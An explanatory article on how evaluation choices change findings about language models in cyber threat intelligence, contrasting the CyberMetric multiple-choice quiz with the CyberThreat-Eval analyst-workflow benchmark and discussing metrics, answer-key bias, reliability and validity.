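# How evaluation design changes conclusions about language models in cybersecurity

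## Threat intelligence work and how a language model is scored on it

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is analysed information about attackers, their methods and their targets, which security teams use to decide what to defend and how. Most of the work is reading and writing, so researchers have tested how much of it a large language model could take over, with conflicting results. *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) gave 30 people and 25 language models a multiple-choice quiz on cybersecurity, and OpenAI's GPT-4o outscored every person, including the experts. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model tasks from the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company and found it weak at much of the job. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) compared the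 two results and concluded that the model's apparent superiority was an artefact of evaluation design. To judge that explanation, readers need some knowledge of what a threat analyst does and how a test scores a model's answers.

### One incident, from news story to intelligence report

Chen and colleagues divide the analyst's work into three stages: triage (choosing which reports matter), deep search (gathering further evidence) and drafting (writing the intelligence report). An incident from early 2026 illustrates each stage.

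In January of that year, hackers posing as Ukraine's weather service emailed malicious Microsoft Office documents to more than 60 addresses, most of them at Ukrainian state bodies, according to The Record's *Russian state hackers exploit new Microsoft Office flaw in attacks on Ukraine*. Opening the attachment triggered a newly disclosed flaw in Office and installed Covenant, a tool used by professional security testers and now also by attackers. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, blamed APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The security company Zscaler saw the same group exploiting the flaw in Slovakia and Romania.

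This news story is one of many that a crawler, a program that collects web pages, has added to the analyst's queue. In triage, the analyst first decides whether to accept or reject the story, and accepts this one because it names an attacker, a method and victims. The analyst then assigns it a priority from a grid of threat types and target types, where 1 is the most urgent and 5 marks a combination that the analysts treat as non-existent.

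The Office attacks fit the grid in more than one place. As a phishing campaign against several countries, they get a 1. As the exploitation of a flaw in a widely used platform, they get a 1 if the flaw was a zero-day (one that attackers exploit before its maker has disclosed it) and a 2 if it was an ordinary flaw with a severity below 9 out of 10. Olyniychuk's *UAC-0001 (APT28) Attack Detection* calls the flaw a zero-day because attackers were already using it when Microsoft announced it. StrikeReady's *APT28's Campaign Leveraging CVE-2026-21509 and Cloud C2 Infrastructure* (2026) calls it a "1-day" because APT28 built its attack just after the announcement. Both descriptions are defensible, but an answer key normally allows only one number.

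In deep search, the analyst follows the links in the first article, writes search queries, looks through commercial feeds and databases, and keeps the pages that add new information. In this example, StrikeReady adds Poland, Slovenia, Turkey, Greece and the United Arab Emirates to the list of target countries, and identifies maritime and transport organisations as particular targets. Olyniychuk supplies file names and a step-by-step account of the infection.

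The search also reveals an error in The Record, which dates Microsoft's disclosure of the flaw to early January. The official entry, MITRE's *Microsoft Office Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), was published on 26 January, and metadata in one of the malicious documents shows it was created at 07:43 UTC the next day. An analyst who copied The Record's date would wrongly conclude that the attackers took weeks to weaponize the flaw, when they did it within a day.

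The analyst drafts the report during the deep search, starting with the first article and revising whenever the search finds something valuable. The work stops when further searching adds nothing substantial. In the finished report, the analyst tells customers who attacked whom and how, gives a timeline and recommends countermeasures. When Chen and colleagues surveyed their own team's analysts, the usual estimate for analysing one incident was several hours.

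### The labels in a finished report

Much of an intelligence report consists of standard labels, which test builders like because each one seems to have a single right answer.

An indicator of compromise (IoC) is a concrete trace of an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). A security team can load a list of IoCs into its tools and search its own network for matches. Olyniychuk's account of the Office attacks includes several, such as a file called EhStoreShell.dll, a scheduled task called OneDriveHealth and traffic to the domain filen.io. These are easy to copy out of an article, but using them takes more care. EhStoreShell.dll has the same name as a genuine Windows component, and filen.io belongs to a legitimate cloud storage service, through which the attackers sent their commands. A company whose staff use that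 service would find many matches unrelated to the Russian attackers.

Analysts also describe how the attackers behaved, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each technique has a code, and a number after a dot marks a more specific sub-technique. Emailing someone a malicious file is T1566.001, Spearphishing Attachment. Getting the victim to open it is T1204.002, Malicious File. Component Object Model hijacking, which made Windows load the fake EhStoreShell.dll, is T1546.015. All three appear on the catalogue's page about the group, *APT28* (MITRE ATT&CK, 2017). Analysts often call such entries TTPs, short for tactics, techniques and procedures.

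News articles rarely print these codes, so the analyst has to read a description of what happened and choose the code that fits. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 catalogue for company networks. The catalogue also changes. The April 2026 edition of *Updates* announced the split of Defense Evasion, a tactic (a broad goal under which the catalogue groups techniques), into Stealth and Defense Impairment. A model that learned the old catalogue could name a tactic that was correct under that catalogue, and a test with a newer answer key would count it as an error.

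A threat actor is the person or group behind an attack. The "APT" in APT28 stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled attackers who pursue their targets over long periods. Security companies track and name these groups independently. *APT28* (Zettl-Schabath, Gschwend and Borrett, 2023) gives Fancy Bear as CrowdStrike's name for the group, Sofacy as Kaspersky's and Pawn Storm as Trend Micro's. MITRE ATT&CK lists 15 aliases and notes that writers have also used two of them, Sofacy and Sednit, for the group's malware.

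Even those 15 names are not the full set. The Record gives BlueDelta as another name for the group, and CERT-UA tracks it as UAC-0001. MITRE's list has neither name, but both appear in the longer list in the *APT28* entry of Malpedia, a reference catalogue of malware. If a test builder used MITRE's list as the answer key, a model that correctly answered "BlueDelta" would be marked wrong.

Three further standards describe the flaw that the attackers exploited:

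- Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier. This one is CVE-2026-21509.
- Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by the underlying mistake. This one is CWE-807, which covers software that relies on untrusted input when it makes a security decision.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. This flaw has a 7.8, which counts as "High".

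The CVSS score combines several ratings. This flaw's score is lower because the attacker needs the victim to do something, such as opening a file, and higher because a successful attack can seriously damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the victim's data. The 7.8 doesn't measure whether anyone is using the flaw. An analyst can check that in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited flaws. NIST's *CVE-2026-21509 Detail* shows that CISA added this one on 26 January, the day it was disclosed, and set a deadline of 16 February for dealing with it.

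### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that scores can be compared across models, or between models and people. Its builders have to make a series of choices, and they could choose very differently for the same incident.

Benchmark builders first choose the task, which could be to name the group that exploited CVE-2026-21509, set a priority, list techniques or write the entire report. They also choose what material to supply. In a closed-book test the model gets only the question and must answer from memory, which it can't do if its training ended before January 2026. If it is given The Record's article, the same model only has to find the name. It also matters whether the builders supply a convenient excerpt or a complete document. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*,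 ran their tests on an existing public collection of 350 real threat reports. These average about 3,000 words, and a report on one attack often mentions other groups and attacks.

The answer format also affects the score, because picking APT28 from four options is easier than naming it unprompted. The scoring code, which compares the model's output with the answer key, can affect it too. If the code checks only for the letter B and the model writes "Fancy Bear", another name for APT28, the model may get no credit for a correct answer. A score of 80% also means little unless we know who else took the test, since it would look different beside the scores of beginners, analysts with ten years' experience, or analysts using a search engine.

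That leaves the metric, the formula that turns right and wrong answers into a score. Multiple-choice quizzes are usually scored by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Accuracy does not suit a task such as listing the IoCs in a report, where a model can include things that are not IoCs and also miss real ones.

Precision and recall measure these two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of the items a model selected that were right. Recall is the share of the right items that it selected. Suppose a report contains 10 IoCs, and a model lists 8 items, of which 6 are real IoCs and 2 are not. Then

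precision = 6 / 8 = 0.75

recall = 6 / 10 = 0.60

Researchers often combine the two into a single number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. If a second model listed 40 items from the same report, including all 10 real IoCs, its recall would be 1.00 and its precision 0.25. An ordinary average would give it 0.63, close to the first model's 0.68, but its F1 would be 0.40.

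F1 has a drawback too, since it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. A model with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75 has the same F1 as the first model above, but a security team might strongly prefer one over the other, because a false IoC can lead the team to block a harmless website, while a missed one can leave an intruder in the network.

### Reliability and validity

A benchmark is reliable if it gives the same score when it is run again. Language models make this harder because most of them generate text partly at random. Tihanyi and colleagues warn that the same model's score on their quiz can shift by 3 to 4 percentage points between runs, which is about three questions on the 80-question version that the human participants took.

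Mezzi and colleagues tested how consistent the models were by giving each one the same input ten times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero, and calculating the range within which the average score was likely to fall. The scores still varied. The widest range was for Google's Gemini, whose recall ran from 0.19 to 0.25 when it had to list, without a report to read, the flaws that a given group had exploited. GPT-4o was much steadier at picking out the attacker's name from a report. With a few worked examples in its instructions, its precision was 0.84 at both ends of the range, which means that about one in six of the names it gave was wrong.

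The answer key can also be unreliable. For the reasons above, one competent analyst could give the Office attacks a 1 and another a 2, and a model's score would then depend on which of them wrote the key.

Validity, unlike reliability, is about whether a score measures what people claim it measures. Suppose a model picks APT28 from four options every time someone asks who exploited CVE-2026-21509. That is good evidence that the model knows this fact, but poor evidence that it could have attributed the attack itself from emails, file names and server records. Repeating the question a hundred times would make the score more reliable, but it wouldn't provide better evidence that the model can attribute attacks.

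Mezzi and colleagues object that earlier studies tested how well models extract threat information from single sentences and short paragraphs, and that the high scores were then taken as a guide to how the models would handle real reports. Such scores may accurately measure how well a model reads a paragraph, but a test's validity depends on the claim it has to support. For example, a quiz that fairly tests what a model remembers may be a bad test of whether it can sort an analyst's queue.

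## Multiple-choice tests in which models beat security experts

CyberMetric's questions are short and factual, each with four options and one right answer. One asks which document gives the recommendation for elliptic curve cryptography, a method of encrypting data. Another asks how network engineers abbreviate the subnet mask 255.255.248.0. Tihanyi and colleagues built 10,000 questions in 2024, plus smaller sets that take fewer resources to run. Human participants took only the smallest set, CyberMetric-80.

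### How the questions were made

Tihanyi and colleagues collected 580 documents totaling more than 100,000 pages, including standards, books, research papers and the technical specifications behind the internet. They removed prefaces, reference lists and similar material, then split the remaining text into chunks. From this text, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote ten questions for every 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) and the first draft of the answer key.

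Several more models and a team of people then cleaned up the result. An early version of the paper gives the count after each step:

| Step | Who did it | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Write questions and answers | GPT-3.5 | 11,000 |
| Remove irrelevant questions | Falcon-180B and human reviewers | 10,560 |
| Correct grammar, remove questions that make no sense without their source | T5 and Falcon-180B | 10,470 |
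| Flag answers that look wrong, then check them | GPT-4, then human experts | 10,170 |
| Remove near-duplicates | Falcon-180B | 10,000 |

Falcon-180B is an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. T5 is an older Google model that the team used to correct grammar.

The flagging step matters most for the comparison with people. In the early version, Tihanyi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag questions where it was very confident that the answer key was wrong, and it flagged about 1,620. In the final paper, they say they used three models for flagging: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "Mistral7x8b", presumably Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Human experts then reviewed the flagged questions, which took more than 200 hours.

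Many of the flags were justified. Some questions had two correct answers, some repeated an error in the source, and others were out of date. For example, the answer key for a question about the dominant web server listed Apache, which was correct when the source was published in 2015 but wrong by 2023.

Having experts check only the questions that a model disputes is a sensible use of their time, but it can make the test favor that model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-3.5 put a wrong answer in the key for 100 questions. GPT-4 disputes 70 of those answers, and experts correct them. On the other 30, GPT-4 makes the same mistake as GPT-3.5, so no expert reviews them and the wrong answers stay in the key. When GPT-4 takes the finished test, it gets 30 marks for wrong answers, and a person who answers those questions correctly gets none for them.

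Ambiguous questions can have a similar effect. If reviewers delete an ambiguous question because GPT-4's answer differed from the key, they remove a question that GPT-4 would have got wrong. Ambiguous questions on which GPT-4 happened to match the key stay in, and people can still get them wrong.

Six of the 25 models beat the best human participant. Five of the six had helped write or filter the questions or were closely related to a model that had; the exception was Google's Gemini-pro. This overlap may have inflated their scores, but anyone building a dataset would pick strong models to help, and strong models would do well on the test anyway.

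To tell the two explanations apart, we would need each model's scores on the same questions with and without the filtering, or a second quiz filtered by unrelated models. Tihanyi and colleagues report neither. They report that GPT-4 agreed with 85% of the key before human review and that a later version of GPT-4 scored 94.3% on the 500-question set afterwards, but those figures cover different questions, and any competent model should do better once the bad questions are removed.

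A panel of experts, each with at least ten years' experience and recognised certifications, chose the 80 questions that people answered, so these questions were less likely to have wrong answers marked as correct. However, the panel chose from a pool that the models had already filtered.

### What the volunteers scored

Tihanyi and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers through their own social networks and from universities, research institutions and the Big Four consulting firms. The volunteers answered the 80 questions in an online form without looking anything up. Experts typically took 40 to 60 minutes.

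Two volunteers with no cybersecurity experience broke the rule by using GPT-3.5. They scored 87.50% and 83.75%, while no other beginner scored above 63.75%. Both admitted using the model after the researchers found that 92% of their wrong answers matched its answers. With help from a fairly weak model, two novices had apparently scored as well as people with ten years of experience, at least on this quiz. Their scores stood out because they were beginners, so an experienced person who looked up answers would have been harder to spot.

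After those two were disqualified, 19 experienced participants and nine beginners remained. The paper reports a mean of 72.24% for the experienced group, but the individual scores it lists average 75.33%. Omitting one of the two scores of 58.75% from the sum but still dividing by 19 gives exactly 72.24%, so the discrepancy is probably a spreadsheet error.

The slip costs the experts three points. The choice of which people to count as experts makes a much bigger difference, as the recalculated means show:

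| Group | People | Mean score | GPT-4o's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 9 | 46.53% | 49.7 |
| 1 to 5 years | 10 | 69.75% | 26.5 |
| 5 to 10 years | 4 | 76.25% | 20.0 |
| More than 10 years | 5 | 85.75% | 10.5 |
| All experienced participants | 19 | 75.33% | 20.9 |
| Best individual | 1 | 88.75% | 7.5 |

More than half of the "experienced" group had five years or less in the field. Counting only people with more than ten years' experience as experts halves GPT-4o's lead. Correcting for lucky guesses would also change these gaps.

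The subgroups are too small to support much beyond that. Five volunteers from the researchers' own contacts provide little evidence about veterans in general, and years of experience are only a rough guide to knowledge. Two people with one to five years of experience scored 87.50% and 86.25%, level with the second- and third-best veterans.

### Six questions apart

GPT-4o answered 77 of the 80 questions correctly. The highest-scoring person, who had a PhD and three professional certifications, answered 71 correctly. It is unclear how much we can conclude from a difference of six questions.

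If we treat the 80 questions as a sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, we can estimate what GPT-4o and the best person would score on the whole pool. The 95% confidence interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits scores close to 100%) is 89.5% to 98.7% for GPT-4o and 80.0% to 94.0% for the best person. These ranges overlap, so the true scores could be much closer than the printed ones, or even equal.

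GPT-4o and the person answered the same questions, so overlapping intervals don't show whether the difference in their scores is due to chance. A more sensitive test uses only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong, but the totals don't show how many of those there were. If the person missed all three of the questions that GPT-4o missed, they differed on six questions, and GPT-4o got all six right. Two equally good candidates would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. If their mistakes didn't overlap at all, they differed on twelve questions, and GPT-4o got nine of them right. A split at least that lopsided would happen about 15% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure below 5%, and it is only that low in the first case.

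Scores also varied between runs by about three questions, half of GPT-4o's lead over the best person, which adds to the doubt. Tihanyi and colleagues ran each model four times for the early version of the paper. GPT-4 got between 75 and 78 questions right. GPT-3.5 scored 90.00%, 87.50%, 85.00% and 87.50%, so it beat the best person in one run and scored lower in the other three.

Even so, the best models of 2024 answered more of these questions correctly than the typical professional in the study. The 19 experienced participants averaged about 60 correct answers to GPT-4o's 77, and none of them scored that high. Sampling error and variation between runs are both far too small to explain the 17-question gap.

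In the abstract of the early version, Tihanyi and colleagues wrote that models "outperformed humans in almost every aspect of cybersecurity", which an 80-question quiz can't establish. In the final paper, they say more cautiously that the top models were more accurate than people on CyberMetric-80, and they offer the results as a reference for comparing general cybersecurity knowledge. They also note that highly experienced people still beat the small models.

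The early version also gives a plausible explanation for the result, which is that the sources hold so much information that a person would struggle to get all the details right. Few professionals memorise standards documents, since they can look them up at work, but a language model may well have seen many of the same documents in training.

Some of the questions that people found hardest fit this explanation. At most a quarter of the participants knew which document covers elliptic curve cryptography. But at most a quarter also gave the expected answer to "What is the purpose of implementing monitoring systems?", which is no better than guessing. Most of these security professionals presumably know what monitoring is for, so the answer key probably followed the emphasis of one source.

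Many models did badly on questions about recent changes in official advice. For example, older guidelines recommended that organisations make staff change their passwords every 30 days, while newer guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, advises against routine changes. Models trained mostly on older documents tended to give the older answer. Models also made mistakes in small calculations. Mixtral, one of the best models on the quiz, got a six-digit binary sum wrong even after the researchers reworded the prompt.

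### Scores since 2024

Newer models usually outscore people on CyberMetric-80. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested 45 models on it, and 38 of them beat the best person from the 2024 study, while one tied. The lowest score, 83.8%, came from a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run on a laptop. Even that model scored well above the average experienced participant.

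The quiz no longer distinguishes between the top models, so the order of their scores is not a useful guide for choosing one. Llama 3.1 405B answered all 80 questions correctly. GPT-5 got 78 right (97.5%), as did ten other models, including Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, scored 95.0%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest Qwen3 model in the test scored 91.2%, while a Qwen3 model about thirty times smaller scored 95.0%.

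Models from Anthropic, Alibaba and the Chinese company Moonshot, none of which had a part in making the quiz, now score as well as OpenAI's. Filtering that favoured the models used to build the quiz is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why models do so well on it. This evidence is imperfect, because the questions have been public since 2024 and newer models may have trained on them.

That can't explain the rise in Llama 2 70B's score, because Meta released the model in 2023, before the quiz existed. It scored 75.0% in the 2024 paper and 86.2% when Keppler and colleagues tested it. The model had not changed, so the difference almost certainly comes from how they ran the test. They showed each model five worked examples before every question and set the randomness to zero. Compared with the same human scores, Llama 2 moved from the average of all the experienced participants to slightly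 above the average of those with more than ten years' experience.

A larger set of questions makes scores steadier, but models still score near the maximum. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) ran each model five times on the 2,000-question version of CyberMetric. Scores typically varied by only 0.2 to 0.5 points between runs, much less than on the 80-question version. But GPT-5 scored 94.1%, only about one point more than the much older Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 93.0%. On a multiple-choice test about threat intelligence in the same report, GPT-5 led Llama 3.3 by almost 13 points.

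Models from 2026 show similar results on the 500-question version. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on it, after standardising the instructions and marking because the original prompt confuses some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.2%, GPT-5.4 96.0%, Qwen3.6 95.6% and Gemma-4 95.2%. The highest and lowest of these four scores differ by 1 point, or five questions, and the sampling error on each score is close to 2 points either way.

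The quiz can still identify weaker models. The two lowest scores, 85.2% and 86.0%, came from small models specially trained for cybersecurity.

Berriche and colleagues also looked for errors in the answer keys of eight benchmarks. They flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same option and the key had a different one. They found 795 such questions in one benchmark and 216 in another, but none in CyberMetric. The 200 hours of human checking may have removed the errors there. But the count would also be zero if models had already filtered out answers that differed from their own, and this method can't detect an error that the models share with the key.

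### Why researchers still use multiple choice

Keppler and colleagues credit multiple-choice tests with "measurability and scalability". A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. Berriche and colleagues gave each of their ten models 48,662 questions, most of them multiple choice. Grading intelligence reports is much slower because someone has to read each one.

The marking is also objective in the limited but useful sense that, once the answer key exists, any two markers will give the same score, whereas two analysts can reasonably give the same attack different priorities. Other researchers can repeat the test years later, which is how we know that Llama 2's score moved by 11 points. People and models can also answer identical questions under the same marking scheme. A volunteer can finish CyberMetric-80 in under an hour, so a human comparison is practical, even if this one was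 small.

CyberMetric's main problem today is that its questions are too easy. Berriche and colleagues had four language models classify each benchmark's questions as testing recall or analysis, and more than 95% of CyberMetric's were classified as recall.

Keppler and colleagues reached a similar view by a different method. They ranked the questions by how many models got them right and split them into easy, medium and hard thirds. They had GPT-5 describe how the thirds differed and use its descriptions to sort questions it hadn't seen. On CyberMetric-80, GPT-5 did worse than random guessing would. The researchers' explanation, that the quiz has too few hard questions for a "hard" third to mean anything, is convincing despite the tiny sample.

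Harder multiple-choice questions still separate the models. Keppler and colleagues built new tests from practice questions for professional certificates and checked the answer keys by hand. GPT-3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored only 2.5 points apart on CyberMetric-80, but on questions for certificates from Cisco, which makes networking equipment, GPT-3.5 scored 67.0% and Claude 89.5%.

The models did even worse on specialised material. On 53 questions about a security standard for industrial control systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 80%. On 141 questions about the products of Fortinet, a firewall maker, the best score was 62.4%. For a company that wants a model to help configure Fortinet firewalls, that figure is more useful than any CyberMetric score.

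The "human expert baseline" in these newer tests is 80%, a typical pass mark for professional certificates. With that pass mark, all 45 models would pass CyberMetric-80 and 11 of the 19 experienced volunteers would fail it, but every model fails the Fortinet test. No people sat the newer tests, so we can't tell how many working professionals would score above 62.4% on the Fortinet questions.

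## Testing the work of a threat analyst from triage to report

Even a hard multiple-choice test leaves out most of an analyst's job. Chen and colleagues compared seven earlier benchmarks and systems and found that none covered triage, deep search and drafting together. CyberThreat-Eval has tasks for all three.

### Tasks from one company's files

Chen and colleagues don't name the company whose analysts supplied the material, but seven of the eight authors list a Microsoft affiliation, and the sample reports recommend Microsoft Defender. Two of the eight, including the lead author, are also at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology or its Guangzhou campus. The work appeared in a journal in December 2025 and as a preprint in March 2026.

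Security experts wrote the answer key. The tasks differ in size and in what they ask for:

| Task | Material | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 488 articles | Accept or reject each article and set a priority |
| Deep search | 55 articles | Find web pages that add information about the incident |
| IoC extraction | 1,310 IoCs | List the IoCs in each article |
| Technique mapping | 1,565 technique labels | Name the ATT&CK techniques that each article describes |
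| Threat-actor profile | 412 articles | Describe who carried out the attack |
| Root-cause narrative | 412 articles | Explain how the attack worked and what made it possible |

The answer key for indicators of compromise (IoCs) was fairly easy to write, but the technique labels depended on the annotators' judgement. Chen and colleagues don't report how many annotators there were or how often two of them chose the same labels.

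All four models came from OpenAI. Two were GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason before it answers. The other two were versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that the team had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the company's own security data. That data included questions with answers, technique mappings and examples of how to call software tools. The team didn't test GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning.

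The benchmark covers the whole workflow but tests each task separately, so errors in one task don't affect the next. Wrongly rejecting an article in triage doesn't lower a model's deep search score, and a false IoC never ends up in a customer's report. The benchmark also doesn't grade a complete report with a timeline and countermeasures.

In triage, the models accepted nearly every relevant article and many irrelevant ones. This table gives the results for the later stages, with the six narrative scores averaged into one figure out of 5:

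| Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful pages per incident | 3.54 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| IoC precision | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Technique precision | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Technique recall | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Threat-actor profile | 1.52 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 2.60 |
| Root-cause narrative | 3.63 | 4.66 | 4.45 | 3.81 |

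### Looking for more evidence

In the deep search task, each model started from one article and searched the web for others about the same incident. A language model then compared every page from the search with the first article and decided whether the page added anything.

Over the 55 incidents, GPT-4o found about 195 useful pages and o3-mini about 165. The fine-tuned GPT-4o found 21, so it found none for at least 34 incidents. It also took 951 seconds per incident, compared with 485 for plain GPT-4o.

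Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models searched less because their training had taught them more about specific incidents. Even if that explains why they stopped early, they still needed to search, because an analyst needs pages to cite and a model's training can't cover incidents that happened after it. Fine-tuning on questions with ready answers may also have made the models more likely to answer without searching.

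Under the grading instructions, a page needed only to add a new fact or detail to count as useful. It didn't have to be about the same incident. For the Office attacks of January 2026, an article about an older APT28 campaign could have passed. Three pages that all added the same fact would have counted as three useful pages.

The test also had no list of the pages that an analyst had found for each incident, so it could not measure recall. For the Office attacks, a model that missed StrikeReady's detailed analysis but found three rewritten news stories, each with one new quotation, would have scored higher than a model that found only that analysis.

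### Indicators of compromise

Precision was highest on IoC extraction. About one in nine of the items that the fine-tuned GPT-4o listed were wrong, as were about three in ten of those that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini listed.

In one error that Chen and colleagues print, a model found a string beginning "96ad4e" in an article and listed it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. The string was a commit ID, the label that version-control software gives to a saved change in a program's code. Git, the most widely used software of this kind, normally computes its commit IDs with SHA-1 too, so the two look alike and only the surrounding text distinguishes them. A security team that searched its network for this "file" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

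Chen and colleagues discuss recall but never report a figure for it, although they had 1,310 labelled IoCs from which to calculate it. A model that listed only 100 items and got 88 right would have a precision of 0.88 but a recall of 0.07.

Newer models can have this problem too, as Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) found in *A SoK for SoCs*. They ran malware in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and gave the logs to three recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 had a precision of 0.78 but found only 365 of the 1,472 labelled indicators, a recall of 0.25. GPT-5.5 did about the same. GLM 5.2, an open model, found 461, but with a precision of 0.51. The models tended to pick out values that looked malicious and miss ordinary-looking file paths that the malware had changed.

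Vasan and colleagues also tried a simple rule of listing everything the malware had created or modified. It found all 1,472 indicators with a precision of 0.41, for an F1 score of 0.58. The three models, which were among the best of 2026, scored lower, at 0.37 to 0.39.

Vasan and colleagues chose to report precision, and all three models beat the rule on that measure. They had a good reason for the choice, because a false indicator, once shared, can set off false alarms at every organisation that blocks it. But precision alone does not show that the models missed about three quarters of the indicators.

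Sandbox logs contain thousands of irrelevant events, whereas many threat articles print their IoCs in a tidy list. GPT-4o's recall on CyberThreat-Eval may therefore have been much higher than 0.25. Without knowing its actual recall, a security team can't use the test to decide whether it could stop checking the articles itself.

### Mapping behaviour to ATT&CK

The models scored lowest on techniques. If the published figures are totals across all 1,565 labels, GPT-4o listed about 1,275 techniques, got 355 of them right and missed the other 1,210 labels in the answer key. o3-mini had the highest precision, 0.35, but lower recall than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o had the best F1 of the four models, 0.25.

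Chen and colleagues give an odd example of a mapping error. They print the model's answer as T1556.004, "Bypass User Account Control", and the correct answer as T1556.004, "Modify Authentication Process: Network Device Authentication". The model had the right code but the wrong name, so its answer would be marked correct if only the codes were compared and wrong if the full text was. They don't explain which comparison they used, or whether a model got any credit for the right technique with the wrong sub-technique.

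*CyberThreat-Eval* concludes that mapping techniques needs deeper reasoning about attackers than these models can manage. That may partly explain the low scores, but GPT-4o's results on this task vary widely between tests. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked it to list the techniques in 150 full reports. With a single plain prompt, its precision was 63% and its recall 53%, both more than double its figures on CyberThreat-Eval. On a corrected version of TRAM, an older dataset, its precision was 10% and its recall 11%.

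Cheng and colleagues ignored sub-techniques, which makes the task easier but probably explains only a little of the gap. When Vasan and colleagues scored their three models with and without sub-techniques, requiring the right sub-technique lowered F1 by at most six points.

The answer keys may matter more, because some ATT&CK techniques are hard to tell apart, even for people. In *SoK*, Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025) give the example of T1112, Modify Registry, and T1547.001, Registry Run Keys. Both involve changing the Windows registry, a database of system settings, but the second covers changes that make a program start automatically. A single sentence from a report may not reveal what the attacker wanted the change to do.

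Automated methods often confuse techniques that have similar descriptions. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) tested 29 methods on 90 reports about three well-known attack campaigns, and this confusion accounted for up to a third of the misclassifications. They note that an earlier comparison by Büchel and colleagues, which took one report at a time, had a best F1 of 72.5%.

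Human annotators disagree too. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled sentences from 83 incident reports with ATT&CK techniques. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Even after the annotators went back over 981 sentences, the average kappa was 0.68, and 49 of the 114 techniques were below the researchers' standard of 0.7. The best of the seven open models tested had an F1 of 0.22, close to GPT-4o's result on CyberThreat-Eval.

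An experienced analyst who took the CyberThreat-Eval technique task would therefore lose marks as well. Chen and colleagues don't report how well their own annotators agreed, so we can't tell how many. GPT-4o's precision of 0.28 is poor, but we don't know how much of the shortfall comes from its mistakes and how much from reasonable differences of opinion.

### Explaining who did it and how

For the 412 narrative articles, each model wrote a profile of the attacker and an explanation of the root cause. GPT-4o then scored each text from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution, using criteria that senior security experts helped write.

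Scores for root causes were high on all six criteria, ranging from 4.4 to 4.8 for o3-mini and from 3.4 to 3.9 for plain GPT-4o, the weakest of the four. Scores for the profiles varied far more. For comprehensiveness, o3-mini scored 3.2 and GPT-4o scored 1.1, where 1 is the lowest possible mark.

A typical weak profile was just the phrase "WIRTE, an APT group linked to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang", which is accurate but not much use to a customer. A defender at a Middle Eastern bank could act on the version the experts wanted, which states that WIRTE has been active since at least 2018, mainly targets governments and financial institutions in the region, and often gets in by emailing malicious Office documents.

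GPT-4o's very low profile scores may be due to short answers rather than poor reasoning. It got 3.9 for clarity when it explained root causes but 2.0 when it described attackers, and there's no obvious reason its prose would become so much less clear. Many of its profiles were probably only a name or a phrase, and the grader marked them down on everything. Asking for a full paragraph might have fixed much of this, but we can't check because Chen and colleagues don't print the instructions that the models received.

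The scoring criteria also conflict with what the experts wanted. A profile gets full marks for attribution only if every detail is clearly linked to the original article. If the article doesn't mention that WIRTE has been active since 2018, a model that added the date from memory could lose a mark for giving the analysts the background they had asked for.

Chen and colleagues conclude from these scores that models are better at explaining how an attack happened than at identifying who was behind it. The scores point that way, but part of the comparison isn't valid because "attribution" in a profile means linking details to their source, while in a root-cause narrative it means naming the right attacker. We can therefore learn very little from the difference between o3-mini's 3.0 for the first and 4.4 for the second.

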